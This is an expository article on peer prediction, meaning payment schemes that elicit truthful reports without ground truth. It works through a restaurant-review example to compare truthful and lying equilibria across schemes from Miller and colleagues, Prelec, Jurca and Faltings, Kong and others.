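# Peer prediction: how comparing reports with those of truthful agents singles out truthful equilibria

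## Asking for information that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people for information that the buyer cannot verify. The buyer asks several people the same question and pays each according to how their report compares with the others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, named the method and developed it for product ratings and refereeing academic papers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes with the same purpose, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use one such scheme to evaluate and train language models.

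Online reviews are the standard case. A review site wants to know whether a restaurant is good, but its staff have not eaten there, so it relies on diners. Too few diners write reviews, because writing one takes time and benefits only other people. Those who do may want to be kind, fear retaliation or have a stake in the result, so unpaid reviews can mislead. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) cites work on Amazon's ratings of books and CDs. Most of those ratings were either very good or very bad, but controlled experiments with the same items found that opinions followed a bell curve, with most people in the middle.

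Peer grading has the same structure. In a large course, students grade one another's essays because the teacher has no time to read them all. A student can save time by giving every essay a B without opening it, and the teacher would have to read the essays to notice. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*, suppose that teaching assistants can regrade only a few of the essays, with some error.

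Image labels are another example. The ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, showed the same picture to two strangers, who each typed words for it and scored when they typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013) report in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that the game collected labels for over one hundred million images. Its makers wanted the labels to train computer vision systems and had no list of right answers to check the players against.

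A buyer may be unable to check a report for several reasons. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, mention questions with no true answer, such as those about personal taste, and questions whose answer lies far in the future or costs too much to observe. A fact can also be objective but private, such as how often someone's washing machine breaks down. Miller and colleagues add the case of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate. She can always make the outcome match her rating by rating the candidate badly and then vetoing them. Lehmann's example is a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays the adviser only after the quarter ends, the adviser should answer "zero", because a bankrupt firm won't pay whatever the answer was.

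In all these situations the buyer has only the reports to go by. Waggoner and Chen define the problem this way. Respondents care only about their payment, which can depend on the reports and on what the designer knows beforehand about the respondents' information, but not on the true state of the world. So if every diner reports a good meal, the site must pay the same sums whether the restaurant is good or bad. A flat fee would compensate diners for their effort, but it pays as much for a careless or false report as for a true one. A payment that favors true reports has to compare one diner's report with another's. The respondents are then playing a game with one another, since the best report for each depends on what the others do. For this reason Lehmann advises against such schemes wherever the truth will be known in time to score reports against it.

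### One restaurant, two diners

Suppose a restaurant is either good or bad, each with probability 1/2. A diner has a good meal with probability 0.8 if the restaurant is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Given the restaurant's quality, the diners' meals are independent, so one diner's meal helps predict another's only by providing evidence about that quality.

Only the diner herself knows how her meal was. This knowledge is her **private signal**. The numbers 1/2, 0.8 and 0.2 make up the **common prior**, the probabilities that all the diners share, and know they share, before anyone has eaten. In Miller and colleagues' scheme, the designer has to know them too. These are strong assumptions. Waggoner and Chen point out that two people who both judge a restaurant worth four stars may have quite different expectations of how others will rate it, for instance because one of them is picky.

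A diner who has eaten learns something about the restaurant, and through it about other people's meals. **Bayes' rule** gives the amount. The probability that the restaurant is good, given a good meal, is the probability of both together divided by the total probability of a good meal:

P(good restaurant | good meal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Another diner at this restaurant then had a good meal with probability

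0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

After a bad meal, the probability that the restaurant is good is 0.2, and the same sum becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Counting gives the same answer. If one diner goes to each of 100 restaurants, 50 good and 50 bad, then 40 diners have a good meal at a good restaurant and 10 have a good meal at a bad one. If a second diner then goes to each of the 50 restaurants that served a good meal, 32 have a good meal at the 40 good ones and 2 at the 10 bad ones, which makes 34 out of 50, or 0.68.

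Payment by comparison is possible only because 0.68 and 0.32 differ. If they were equal, a diner could infer nothing about anyone else's meal from her own. Two diners with opposite meals would then expect the same payment for any given report, so comparing reports could not give them a reason to report differently. Miller and colleagues require that different signals lead to different beliefs about another person's signal, a condition they call stochastic relevance, and they show that it fails only by coincidence.

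The two beliefs fall on either side of one half here, but they need not. Jurca and Faltings describe a client who hires a plumber and believes he is good with probability 0.8. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time, and bad ones 15% of the time. After good work, she expects the next client to be satisfied with probability 0.87, and after bad work, with probability 0.39. In the example that Miller and colleagues use, these probabilities are 0.71 and 0.54, so even a disappointed customer thinks the next one is more likely than not to be pleased.

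### What a report earns

The simplest way to compare reports is the agreement payment, which pays a diner one dollar if her report matches that of one other diner, her peer, and nothing otherwise. Her **expected payment** is the average of the possible payments, weighted by their probabilities. If the peer reports truthfully, a diner who had a good meal expects 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 = 0.68 dollars for reporting "good" and 0.32 dollars for reporting "bad". After a bad meal, she expects 0.32 dollars for reporting "good" and 0.68 dollars for reporting "bad".

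So a diner who expects her peer to tell the truth does best to tell the truth herself, and the same holds for the peer. A set of strategies is a **Nash equilibrium** if nobody can gain by departing from it alone. It is a **strict equilibrium** if anyone who departs alone loses, as here, where a lie costs the diner 0.36 dollars on average. If every report instead earned a flat fee of one dollar, truth-telling by everyone would still be a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, because a liar would be paid the same.

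Paying customers for agreement rewards the truth in this restaurant because the example is symmetric. In Miller and colleagues' example, a disappointed customer has a 0.54 chance of matching another customer's report if she reports a good experience and a 0.46 chance if she reports a bad one, so she does better to lie. They propose paying her for how well her report forecasts the other customer's report, instead of for matching it. This uses proper scoring rules, which are older than peer prediction.

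A **proper scoring rule** is a payment for a forecast that is highest, on average, when the forecaster states what she believes. The best-known example is the quadratic score. The forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome, q₁, q₂ and so on, and if outcome k occurs she receives

2qₖ − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

Take the diner who had a good meal and believes that her peer had one too with probability 0.68. If she states exactly that, the sum of squares is 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.5648. She receives 1.36 − 0.5648 = 0.7952 if the peer's meal was good and 0.64 − 0.5648 = 0.0752 if it was bad. On average that comes to 0.68 × 0.7952 + 0.32 × 0.0752 = 0.5648. Other forecasts earn her less:

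| Stated probability of a good meal | Score if the peer's meal was good | Score if it was bad | Average, for a diner who believes 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.360 |
| 0.68 | 0.795 | 0.075 | 0.565 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.32 | 0.075 | 0.795 | 0.306 |

A forecast of 1 gains a point about two times in three and loses a point otherwise, which on average is worse than an honest forecast. Whatever the forecaster believes, an honest forecast has the highest average score. If she believes p and states q, her average score is 2Σpₖqₖ − Σqₖ², which equals Σpₖ² − Σ(pₖ − qₖ)². Her forecast doesn't affect the first sum, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

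A newspaper can score its weather forecaster this way the next morning. But the diner's forecast is about a meal that only her peer tasted, so the site has to use the peer's report in place of the meal. In Miller and colleagues' method, the diner reports only "good" or "bad", and the site converts her report into a forecast of 0.68 or 0.32 and scores it against her peer's report. If the peer is truthful, the diner earns 0.565 on average by telling the truth and 0.306 by lying, whether her own meal was good or bad.

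### Which equilibrium?

The diner's incentive to be truthful depends on her expecting her peer to be truthful. Suppose she expects her peer to say "good" whatever the meal was like. Under the agreement payment she then earns a dollar by saying "good" and nothing by saying "bad", so everyone saying "good" is also a strict equilibrium. It pays more than the 0.68 that truthful diners earn. Diners who all swap the labels, saying "bad" after a good meal and "good" after a bad one, match as often as truthful diners do. Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, describes image-labeling players who all type "horse" for every picture and collect the reward every time without needing to look at the screen.

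Waggoner and Chen prove that every scheme with a finite list of possible reports has at least one equilibrium in which the reports do not depend on the signals. Jurca and Faltings had earlier found that in schemes with two possible reports and a single peer, at least one lying equilibrium pays the agents more than the honest one. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists the many equilibria besides the truthful one as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice, the other being that the designer must know the prior. Telling the truth and always reporting "horse" are both Nash equilibria, so some further criterion is needed to single out the truthful one.

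One proposal relies on cross-examination, which scores an agent's report against that of a peer who may be a truthful agent. A truthful agent always reports their signal, whatever the payment, while a selfish agent reports whatever earns the highest payment on average. The truthful share, written ε, is the probability that a randomly drawn peer is a truthful agent. A selfish diner who plans to report "good" after a bad meal therefore faces a probability ε that her peer will report his own meal truthfully. Nobody has to know which diners are truthful, whereas with a trusted report, such as a teaching assistant's grade, the designer knows that the report is honest. A designer can also supply the truthful agents. Waggoner and Chen consider placing a trustworthy player at random in perhaps one game in every thousand, so that one such player serves a thousand questions.

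There are four main views on how to single out the truthful equilibrium. The first is that it is enough to make truth a strict equilibrium, because a rater who believes the others are honest, as Miller and colleagues assume, does best by being honest too. The second is that truth must also pay more than every other equilibrium, so that agents who compare them prefer it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) belongs to this line of work. The third is that the possible presence of a truthful agent can make the other equilibria risky, or remove them and leave truth as the only one. An early related paper, *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), uses trusted reports to remove the dishonest equilibria. The fourth view does not rely on comparing peers' reports. Gao and colleagues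 would pay each agent for agreeing with a trusted evaluation some of the time, and pay unconditionally the rest of the time.

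## The first view: it is enough that truth is a strict equilibrium

On the first view, a designer only needs to make truth-telling a strict equilibrium. Miller and colleagues designed their method to do this.

### From a report to a payment

In the restaurant example, the site turns a diner's report into a forecast of 0.68 or 0.32 that her peer will report "good". It keeps his report hidden until she has given hers, and then pays her the quadratic score of the forecast. She receives 0.7952 if the two reports match and 0.0752 if they do not. That is a fixed 0.0752 plus 0.72 for a match, so here the method is the agreement payment on a different scale. That happens only because the example is symmetric. In Miller and colleagues' own example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a customer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if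 it is low. The quadratic score turns the resulting forecasts into the following payments:

| Customer's report | Forecast that the peer reports "good" | Payment if he does | Payment if he reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.71 | 0.832 | −0.008 |
| "bad" | 0.54 | 0.577 | 0.417 |

A customer who reports "bad" earns more when her peer reports "good" than when he also reports "bad", because the forecast attached to her report still gives "good" the higher probability. But her payment varies less with his report than if she had reported "good", which suits someone who thinks a second disappointment fairly likely. A disappointed customer, who would lie under the agreement payment, now expects 0.503 from telling the truth and 0.445 from lying.

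Miller and colleagues work this example with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The disappointed customer expects a score of −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying. Any other strictly proper scoring rule would also work. The site can add a constant to every payment so that nobody owes money, without changing which report is best.

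### The proof, and the conditions it depends on

Write g(k | s) for the probability that a diner with signal s gives to her peer having signal k. If the peer is truthful, this is also the probability that he reports k. When the diner reports a, the site scores the forecast g(· | a), so she expects

Σₖ g(k | s) × R(k, g(· | a))

where R(k, q) is the score of forecast q when the peer reports k. A strictly proper scoring rule makes this sum highest when the forecast equals her belief g(· | s), and lower for every other forecast. Reporting a = s gives exactly that forecast. Any other report gives a different forecast, provided that different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, and so it earns strictly less. The same reasoning applies to the peer and to everyone else, so truth-telling by all is a strict equilibrium.

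With the quadratic score, lying lowers an agent's expected score by the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts. In the restaurant example, this is 0.36² + 0.36² = 0.2592, the difference between the expected scores of 0.5648 for the truth and 0.3056 for a lie.

Miller and colleagues call the condition on beliefs stochastic relevance. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that no scheme can work without a version of it, even if the designer knows the prior.

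The proof also assumes that the site's forecast is the one the diner would make herself. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who knows enough computer science to guess how the computer scientists will rate a proposal. The scoring system forecasts their ratings from hers alone, so she can do better by misreporting her rating to bring the forecast closer to what she expects of her colleagues. They propose asking for ratings on several dimensions, chosen so that, given those ratings, nothing else a rater knows helps to predict the next report. Restaurant reviewers, for example, might rate food, decor and service separately.

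The incentive to be truthful can also fail because reviews usually arrive one after another. Miller and colleagues allow for this order by updating the prior after each report and scoring each rater against the next one. But the last rater has no later report to be scored against, so she has no reason to be truthful. The rater before her then has none either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by having the last few raters report without seeing one another's reviews. With ten raters, the site can score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth.

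### What strictness promises

Strict truthfulness concerns one person at a time. A diner who lies when all the others are truthful loses money on average, and the designer can set the size of that loss by multiplying every payment by the same constant, which leaves the best report unchanged. Suppose the restaurant's owner offers a diner five dollars to call a bad meal good. Lying costs her an average of 0.2592 times the constant, so with any constant above 19.3 she loses more than she gains from the bribe.

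The site can use the same constant to compensate diners for effort. A diner who reports without noticing her food thinks her peer is as likely to say "good" as "bad", so she expects 0.4352 whichever she reports. Paying attention and telling the truth raises her expected payment by 0.1296. If paying attention costs her the equivalent of a dollar, the site has to multiply the payments by a little over 7.7 to make it worthwhile.

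Because the loss from lying is strict, a diner who thinks there is a slight chance that her peer will lie still does best to tell the truth. But strictness does not guarantee that truth is best for a diner who expects most others to lie, or that a group of diners cannot gain by changing their reports together. If a diner had a bad meal and is sure that her peer will say "good", she loses 0.72 by telling the truth. If both always say "good", each earns 0.7952, which is more than truthful diners earn and is the starting point of the second view.

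### Weaker and stronger kinds of truthfulness

Later authors have defined several other standards. The table applies each of them to the restaurant, with the quadratic score and a single peer.

| Standard | What it requires | The restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If all others tell the truth, no other report pays more | Passes |
| Strict | If all others tell the truth, every other report pays less | Passes: 0.565 for truth, 0.306 for a lie |
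| Informed | Truth is an equilibrium, no other set of strategies pays more, and reports that ignore the signals pay less | Fails: always saying "good" pays 0.795 |
| Strong | Truth is a strict equilibrium and pays more than every other equilibrium, though swapping the labels may tie | Fails, again because of "good" at 0.795; swapped labels tie at 0.565 |
| Dominant | Truth is best whatever the others do | Fails: after a bad meal, if the peer always says "good", truth pays 0.075 and a lie 0.795 |
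| Unique | Truth is the only equilibrium | Fails: everyone saying "good" is another |

A flat fee passes the weak test and would also pass the dominance test. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) therefore adds a condition to the definition of dominance: if the others are truthful, truth must pay strictly more than reports that ignore the signal.

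Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) introduced informed truthfulness in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. They worried that, in practice, agents would skip the effort of getting a signal or misreport the signal they got. An informed-truthful scheme deals with both problems, although some other strategy that uses the signal may pay as much as truthful reporting.

Strong truthfulness allows truth-telling to tie with swapped labels because, as *Carrot and Stick* (2024) points out, a designer cannot tell swapped labels from honest ones without some knowledge of the prior. In the restaurant example, even knowing the prior does not help, since good and bad meals are equally common. In Miller and colleagues' example, 65% of experiences are good, so a site that knew this would notice swapped labels because only 35% of the reports would be good.

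No payment based on two diners' reports about one restaurant can be dominantly truthful in the sense that excludes flat fees. Suppose the peer always says "good". For truth to be best after both a good meal and a bad one, the diner must earn the same from either report. The same holds if the peer always says "bad". Her report therefore can't affect her payment, so for her the scheme is a flat fee.

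Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids this by asking each agent several similar questions, at least four if each question has two possible answers. The payment estimates the square of the determinant of a table that gives the probability of each pair of reports. For two truthful diners, the probabilities are 0.34 for both "good", 0.34 for both "bad" and 0.16 for each of the two mixed pairs, so the determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If the peer always says "good", half the entries are zero and so is the determinant, whatever the diner reports, so lying gains her nothing. If the peer is truthful, a diner who always says "good" also makes the determinant zero. If she swaps the labels instead, the determinant is −0.09, which has the same square as 0.09.

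Whether a scheme can make truth the unique equilibrium depends on which equilibria one counts. Waggoner and Chen prove that when payments depend only on reports, there is always an equilibrium in which the reports ignore the signals. Zhang and Chen credit Jurca and Faltings with schemes in which truth is the only equilibrium, but *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* explains that Jurca and Faltings consider only equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy and nobody randomizes. That leaves out, for example, the equilibrium in which the diners in the restaurant all toss coins to choose their reports. Each diner then matches her peer half the time whatever she says, so none can gain by doing anything else.

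Terminology varies between authors. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) calls a scheme truthful if it has a truthful equilibrium, and warns that the literature also uses the word in other ways. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) also requires that equilibrium to pay the most, so the restaurant scheme is truthful only by the 2021 definition. Waggoner and Chen use "strongly truthful" for something close to strictness. They mean that if the others are truthful, any answer that the designer would count as untruthful pays less.

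### When a payment twice as large is not worth twice as much

All these standards compare average payments, which is right only if agents value money in proportion to its amount. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, give two common exceptions. A platform may pay a bonus only to workers whose score passes a threshold, and students who grade one another care more about their final letter grade than about the numerical score that determines it.

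Miller and colleagues' example shows how a threshold can give customers a reason to lie. Suppose the site pays a bonus for any score above 0.6. A disappointed customer who tells the truth scores 0.577 or 0.417 and never gets the bonus, but if she lies she gets it with probability 0.54. If the threshold is lowered to 0.4, the pleased customer has a reason to lie instead, because the truth gets her the bonus with probability 0.71 and reporting "bad" gets it for certain.

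Zhang and colleagues therefore propose **stochastically dominant truthfulness**. If the peer is truthful, a truthful agent must be at least as likely to reach any given score as an agent using any other strategy. Equivalently, truth is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however they value the difference. The restaurant scheme meets this standard because it has only two possible scores, and truth gives the higher one with probability 0.68, compared with 0.32 for a lie.

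They found that no existing scheme meets this condition for every possible pattern of signals. One well-known scheme gives a higher score for a match on a rarer answer. Under this scheme, an agent who always gives the rarest answer has a better chance of the top score than a truthful agent, although her average score is lower.

Any scheme with bounded scores can meet the standard if the designer turns each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Miller and colleagues had suggested this for raters who dislike risk, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it works for anyone who prefers more to less. In the product example, the scores run from −0.008 to 0.832. The site rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and uses the result as the probability of winning. A disappointed customer then wins with probability 0.61 if she tells the truth and 0.54 if she lies, so telling the truth is better for her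 as long as she wants the prize.

But lotteries add noise, which makes it harder to tell a careful worker from a careless one. Zhang and colleagues measure how well scores reveal effort. They divide the rate at which the average score rises with effort by the score's standard deviation. If a platform pays for agreement over 100 questions, replacing the total with a single lottery cuts this measure to a tenth. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each group recovers part of the loss.

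For questions with two possible answers, another scheme is enforced agreement, in which the designer fixes in advance how many of each answer will count. If the numbers are 50 and 50 and a worker says "good" 70 times, the designer changes 20 of those reports, chosen at random, to "bad" and then counts matches. A worker therefore gains nothing by overusing the more common answer. In simulations with 50 agents and 500 tasks, based on real labeling data, this scheme needed the smallest budget to elicit a given level of effort. With more than two possible answers, it is no longer stochastically dominant truthful. Like strictness, this standard concerns one agent facing truthful peers, and it does not limit payments in other equilibria.

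### Doing without a known prior

The site has to know the prior to turn reports into forecasts, and the diners have to share it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), object that if people gave those ratings honestly without a payment scheme, the site doesn't need one, and if they didn't, the site can't rely on the ratings to get the right prior.

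Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, still assumes that the agents share a prior, but the designer need not know it. Each diner reports whether her meal was good and predicts what share of diners will say theirs was. The site pays her both for an accurate prediction and for her report. The payment for the report is the logarithm of a ratio, the actual share of diners who gave that report divided by the average predicted share. A report therefore earns more if it is more common than the diners predicted.

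Suppose many diners go to the restaurant and all report truthfully. If it is good, 80% of them report "good", and the geometric mean of their predictions of that share is about 58%. A report of "good" then earns 0.31 and a report of "bad" loses 0.62. If the restaurant is bad, the two scores are swapped. A diner who had a good meal believes with probability 0.8 that the restaurant is good, so on average her report earns 0.13 if she tells the truth and loses 0.43 if she lies. Telling the truth earns more because diners who had bad meals predict a lower share of "good" reports, which pulls the average prediction below the share she expects.

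The scheme needs a large enough group. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three agents in which telling the truth earns −0.45 on average and lying earns about 0.30. How large the group must be depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know. In the paper's own version, the site takes a second diner's prediction and moves it up if the first diner reported "good" or down if she reported "bad". It then scores the result against a third diner's report. If the first diner had a good meal, she has evidence that the second lacked, so she expects moving his prediction up to make it more accurate, and the quadratic score pays more for a more accurate forecast. In the restaurant example, she expects 0.75 from this part of her payment if she tells the truth and 0.61 if she lies. This version works for any group of three or more,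 but only with two possible signals.

Witkowski and Parkes's 2012 scheme does not need a shared prior. The site asks each diner, before and after her meal, how likely another diner is to have a good one. If her forecast rises, the site infers that her meal was good, and if it falls, that it was bad. It scores both of her forecasts against whether the other diner's meal was good, which it infers in the same way. A travel site could ask at booking and again after the stay. The first forecast must come before the stay, because a guest who gave both afterwards could invent an earlier belief to match a false report. Opinion polls cannot use the method, because people hold their opinions before the pollster asks.

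All of these schemes require the designer to know less, but they still reward truth on the assumption that the other agents are truthful.

### Why expect the others to be truthful?

A diner's best report depends on what she expects from her peer, so holders of the first view need a reason for her to expect the truth. One reason is that truth requires no prior agreement. In the restaurant, two diners who both always say "good" earn as much as two who both always say "bad", but if one always says "good" and the other always says "bad", they earn only 0.0752 each. Strangers who want to ignore their meals therefore have to guess which word the other will pick, and on a ten-point scale they have ten options. Truth stands out because the site has asked for it, and game theorists call an outcome that people settle on because it stands out a **focal point**. (The paper on making truth-telling focal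 uses the word differently, for an equilibrium that pays strictly more than every other.) Loiseau (2016) teaches the method of Miller and colleagues in the course slides *Network Economics* and describes its two constant-report equilibria simply as "less likely".

Truth-telling is also easy for raters to follow and for a site to recommend. The rater has nothing to calculate, since the site does the updating for her. The site can tell its raters that honesty is in their interest if others are honest, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* notes that someone running a real survey would have strong reason to tell them this. Miller and colleagues expect that few raters will check the mathematics, and suggest that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system. They would guard against collusion by choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and by calling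 in an outside expert where the ratings look suspicious.

They also have a way to remove the extra money that raters could earn by colluding. With at least three raters, the site can subtract from each rater's score another rater's score, one that the first rater's report does not affect. The payments then add up to zero, so the raters as a group cannot gain by agreeing to say "good". In the restaurant, diners who all say "good" would each get 0.7952 − 0.7952 = 0, and truthful diners would also average zero. The two equilibria then pay the same, but diners who always say "good" save themselves the trouble of judging the food. And if honest reporting pays nothing on average, the site needs another way to attract reviewers.

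The focal-point argument is weakest when one answer stands out as much as the truth does. If nearly everyone likes a restaurant, diners can easily settle on reporting "good" without talking to each other. Shnayder and colleagues also warn that payment could lead people who would otherwise have been honest to look for the report that pays best. Experimental results differ on how often this happens. The payment rule alone doesn't determine whether diners report truthfully, because it rewards a diner for matching the report she expects from others, and the strictness of the truthful equilibrium gives her no reason to expect others to be truthful.

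## The second view: truth must also pay more than every other equilibrium

On the first view, it is up to the diners to expect honesty from one another. The second view asks more of the payments: diners who compare the equilibria should find that the truth earns them the most. The agreement payment fails this test. In the restaurant it has nine equilibria, of five kinds:

| What every diner does | Average payment | Why nobody gains by departing alone |
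|---|---|---|
| Always says "good", or always says "bad" | 1.00 | Any other report never matches |
| Tells the truth | 0.68 | A lie matches with probability 0.32 |
| Swaps the labels | 0.68 | After a good meal, the peer probably had one too and says "bad" |
| Says "good" after every good meal and after 26% of bad ones (or one of three mirror images of this) | 0.63 | After a bad meal, the peer says "good" exactly half the time, so either report pays 0.50 |
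| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | Every report matches half the time |

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck prove that with two positively correlated signals, the method of Miller and colleagues has between seven and nine equilibria, and that all agents use the same strategy in each one.

The high pay for always saying "good" under the agreement payment is one case of a general problem. Suppose a scheme has two possible reports and a single peer, and truth is a strict equilibrium. Jurca and Faltings show that saying "good" must then pay more than saying "bad" when the peer says "good", and less when he says "bad". The scheme's largest payment therefore goes to a matching pair, either two reports of "good" or two of "bad". If all diners always give that report, they earn the largest payment every time. Truthful diners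 earn it only some of the time, because even a good restaurant serves some bad meals.

### Lowering the pay of the other equilibria

Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck keep the method of Miller and colleagues, in which the designer knows the prior, but change the payments in two steps. The first step is to choose the scoring rule. In Miller and colleagues' example, 65% of customers have a good experience with a product. For this prior, Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck's rule pays nothing for a mismatch, 1 for two reports of "bad" and 0.593 for two reports of "good". The 0.593 is calculated from the customers' beliefs about one another, as the square root of (0.46 × 0.29) / (0.54 × 0.71).

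With these payments, swapping the labels is no longer an equilibrium. When the other customers swap labels, a disappointed customer expects 0.54 from saying "bad" but only 0.28 from saying "good", the report that swapping requires. Truth now pays more than every other equilibrium in which reports depend on experience. However, always saying "bad" still pays 1, and always saying "good" pays 0.593.

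The second step deals with those two. The site fines a rater whenever all the *other* raters give the same report. Her own report has no effect on whether she pays the fine, so it doesn't change which report is best for her, and every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. The fine only changes how much each one pays. It has to be large enough to make always saying "bad" worse than the truth. But honest raters sometimes all agree by chance and pay it too, so it must not wipe out their lead of 0.010 over the next-best equilibrium. In this example both conditions can hold only if there are at least 22 raters. With 22, the formula gives a fine of 0.60:

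| What every customer does | Before the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "bad" | 1.000 | 0.404 |
| Always says "good" | 0.593 | −0.003 |
| Tells the truth | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| Says "bad" after every bad experience and 12% of good ones | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Says "good" after every good experience and 20% of bad ones | 0.426 | 0.406 |
| Says "good" after every bad experience and 48% of good ones | 0.391 | 0.390 |
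| Says "good" 63% of the time, whatever happened | 0.372 | 0.372 |

Truth-telling pays more, but only by 0.001. With more raters, unanimous reports are less likely to occur by chance, and the difference can grow towards 0.010. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck calculate that if a product's satisfaction rate can be anywhere between 50% and 90%, at most 30 raters are needed.

The method cannot distinguish truthful reporting from swapping the labels in the restaurant example. Because good and bad meals are equally common, the two strategies produce the same pairs of reports at the same rates and earn the same on average.

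### Removing the other equilibria

Jurca and Faltings try to eliminate the lying equilibria. They score each report against at least three others, and the payment depends on how many of those are "good". They assume that there are two signals and that the designer knows the prior. The agents may agree on a strategy before they see the product, but they do not randomize and cannot pay one another.

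Suppose four diners review the restaurant. A diner earns a dollar if exactly two of the other three give the same report. If the others are truthful, a diner who had a good meal expects $0.33 from telling the truth and $0.15 from lying. The site also pays one cent to anyone who contradicts three identical reports. If all four always say "good", each earns nothing, and any of them can gain a cent by switching to "bad". So always saying "good" is no longer an equilibrium, and for the same reason neither is always saying "bad". The scheme needs four agents because it must favor "bad" at one count of "good" reports among the other agents and "good" at a higher count, and neither count can be unanimous.

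When all the agents use the same strategy, the only other lying equilibrium is the swap, in which everyone reports the opposite label. Jurca and Faltings state that their payments remove it for every prior, but their proof checks only the two constant equilibria. Whether the swap can be removed depends on the prior. In their plumber example, where three clients in four are satisfied, the designer can remove it by paying between about two and six times as much for "bad" as for "good". In the restaurant example, no payments can remove it. A diner who had a bad meal among diners who swap labels expects the same reports from the others as a diner who had a good meal among truthful diners, so if reporting "good" is best for one, it is best for the other.

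Agents who can coordinate on different strategies always have a lying equilibrium. Under the payments above, three diners can always say "good" while the fourth always says "bad". The three earn a dollar each, the fourth earns a cent, and none of them gains by switching. Jurca and Faltings prove that every scheme has such an equilibrium. If truth is a strict equilibrium, there must be some number of "good" reports from the others at which "good" pays more than "bad". Suppose one more diner than that number always says "good" and the rest always say "bad". Those who say "good" would not gain by switching. If one of the rest would gain by saying "good", she switches, and the same check is repeated for those who remain. The switching ends when nobody else wants to switch or when everyone says "good", and either outcome is an equilibrium.

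Jurca and Faltings respond by paying the cent for unanimity instead of dissent. The lone "bad" diner then prefers to join the other three. For four agents, they check the combinations of strategies and find that the only equilibria are truth and the two constant ones, which pay a cent each. The restaurant's swap is again an exception, but it pays no more than the truth. Truth is then **Pareto-optimal**, meaning that no other equilibrium makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Paying for unanimity also costs the designer less than making truth the only equilibrium.

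No scheme works if the diners tell each other how they will report after eating, because a diner who already knows the others' reports has the same best report whether her own meal was good or bad.

Jurca and Faltings also consider groups in which some agents are always honest. They argue that with the last set of payments, one honest agent among four leaves truth as the only equilibrium for the other three. The restaurant is a counterexample. If three diners always say "good", each earns a dollar when the honest diner had a bad meal, which is half the time, and a diner who switched to "bad" would earn nothing. Each averages $0.50, compared with $0.33 for the truth. Payments that the designer computes for a given number of colluders do better. In most of 5,000 random problems, Jurca and Faltings could make truth each colluder's best report, whatever the other colluders said, as long as no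 more than half the agents colluded.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

These methods all need a designer who knows the prior. The difference payment doesn't, because it uses several similar tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced it in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), where they were mainly concerned with effort. How well a worker judges an image or an essay depends on how hard she tries, and the designer sees neither her effort nor the right answer.

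Suppose two diners have both reviewed one restaurant, and each has also reviewed another that the other has not. The site pays each diner one dollar if their reports on the shared restaurant match, and deducts one dollar if their reports on the two unshared restaurants match. Truthful diners match on the shared restaurant with probability 0.68 and on the unshared ones with probability 0.5, so each earns 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 dollars on average. Diners who always say "good" match in both cases and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Diners who choose their reports by tossing a coin earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average.

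A short formula covers every strategy. Let a be the probability that a diner says "good" after a good meal, minus the probability that she says it after a bad one. Let b be the same difference for her peer. Truth gives 1, swapped labels give −1, and any strategy that ignores the meal gives 0. Both diners have a good meal at a shared restaurant with probability 0.34, compared with 0.25 at unrelated ones. The probability that both *say* "good" is therefore higher at a shared restaurant by (0.34 − 0.25) × ab = 0.09ab. The same holds for "bad", so each diner's average payment is

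0.18 × a × b

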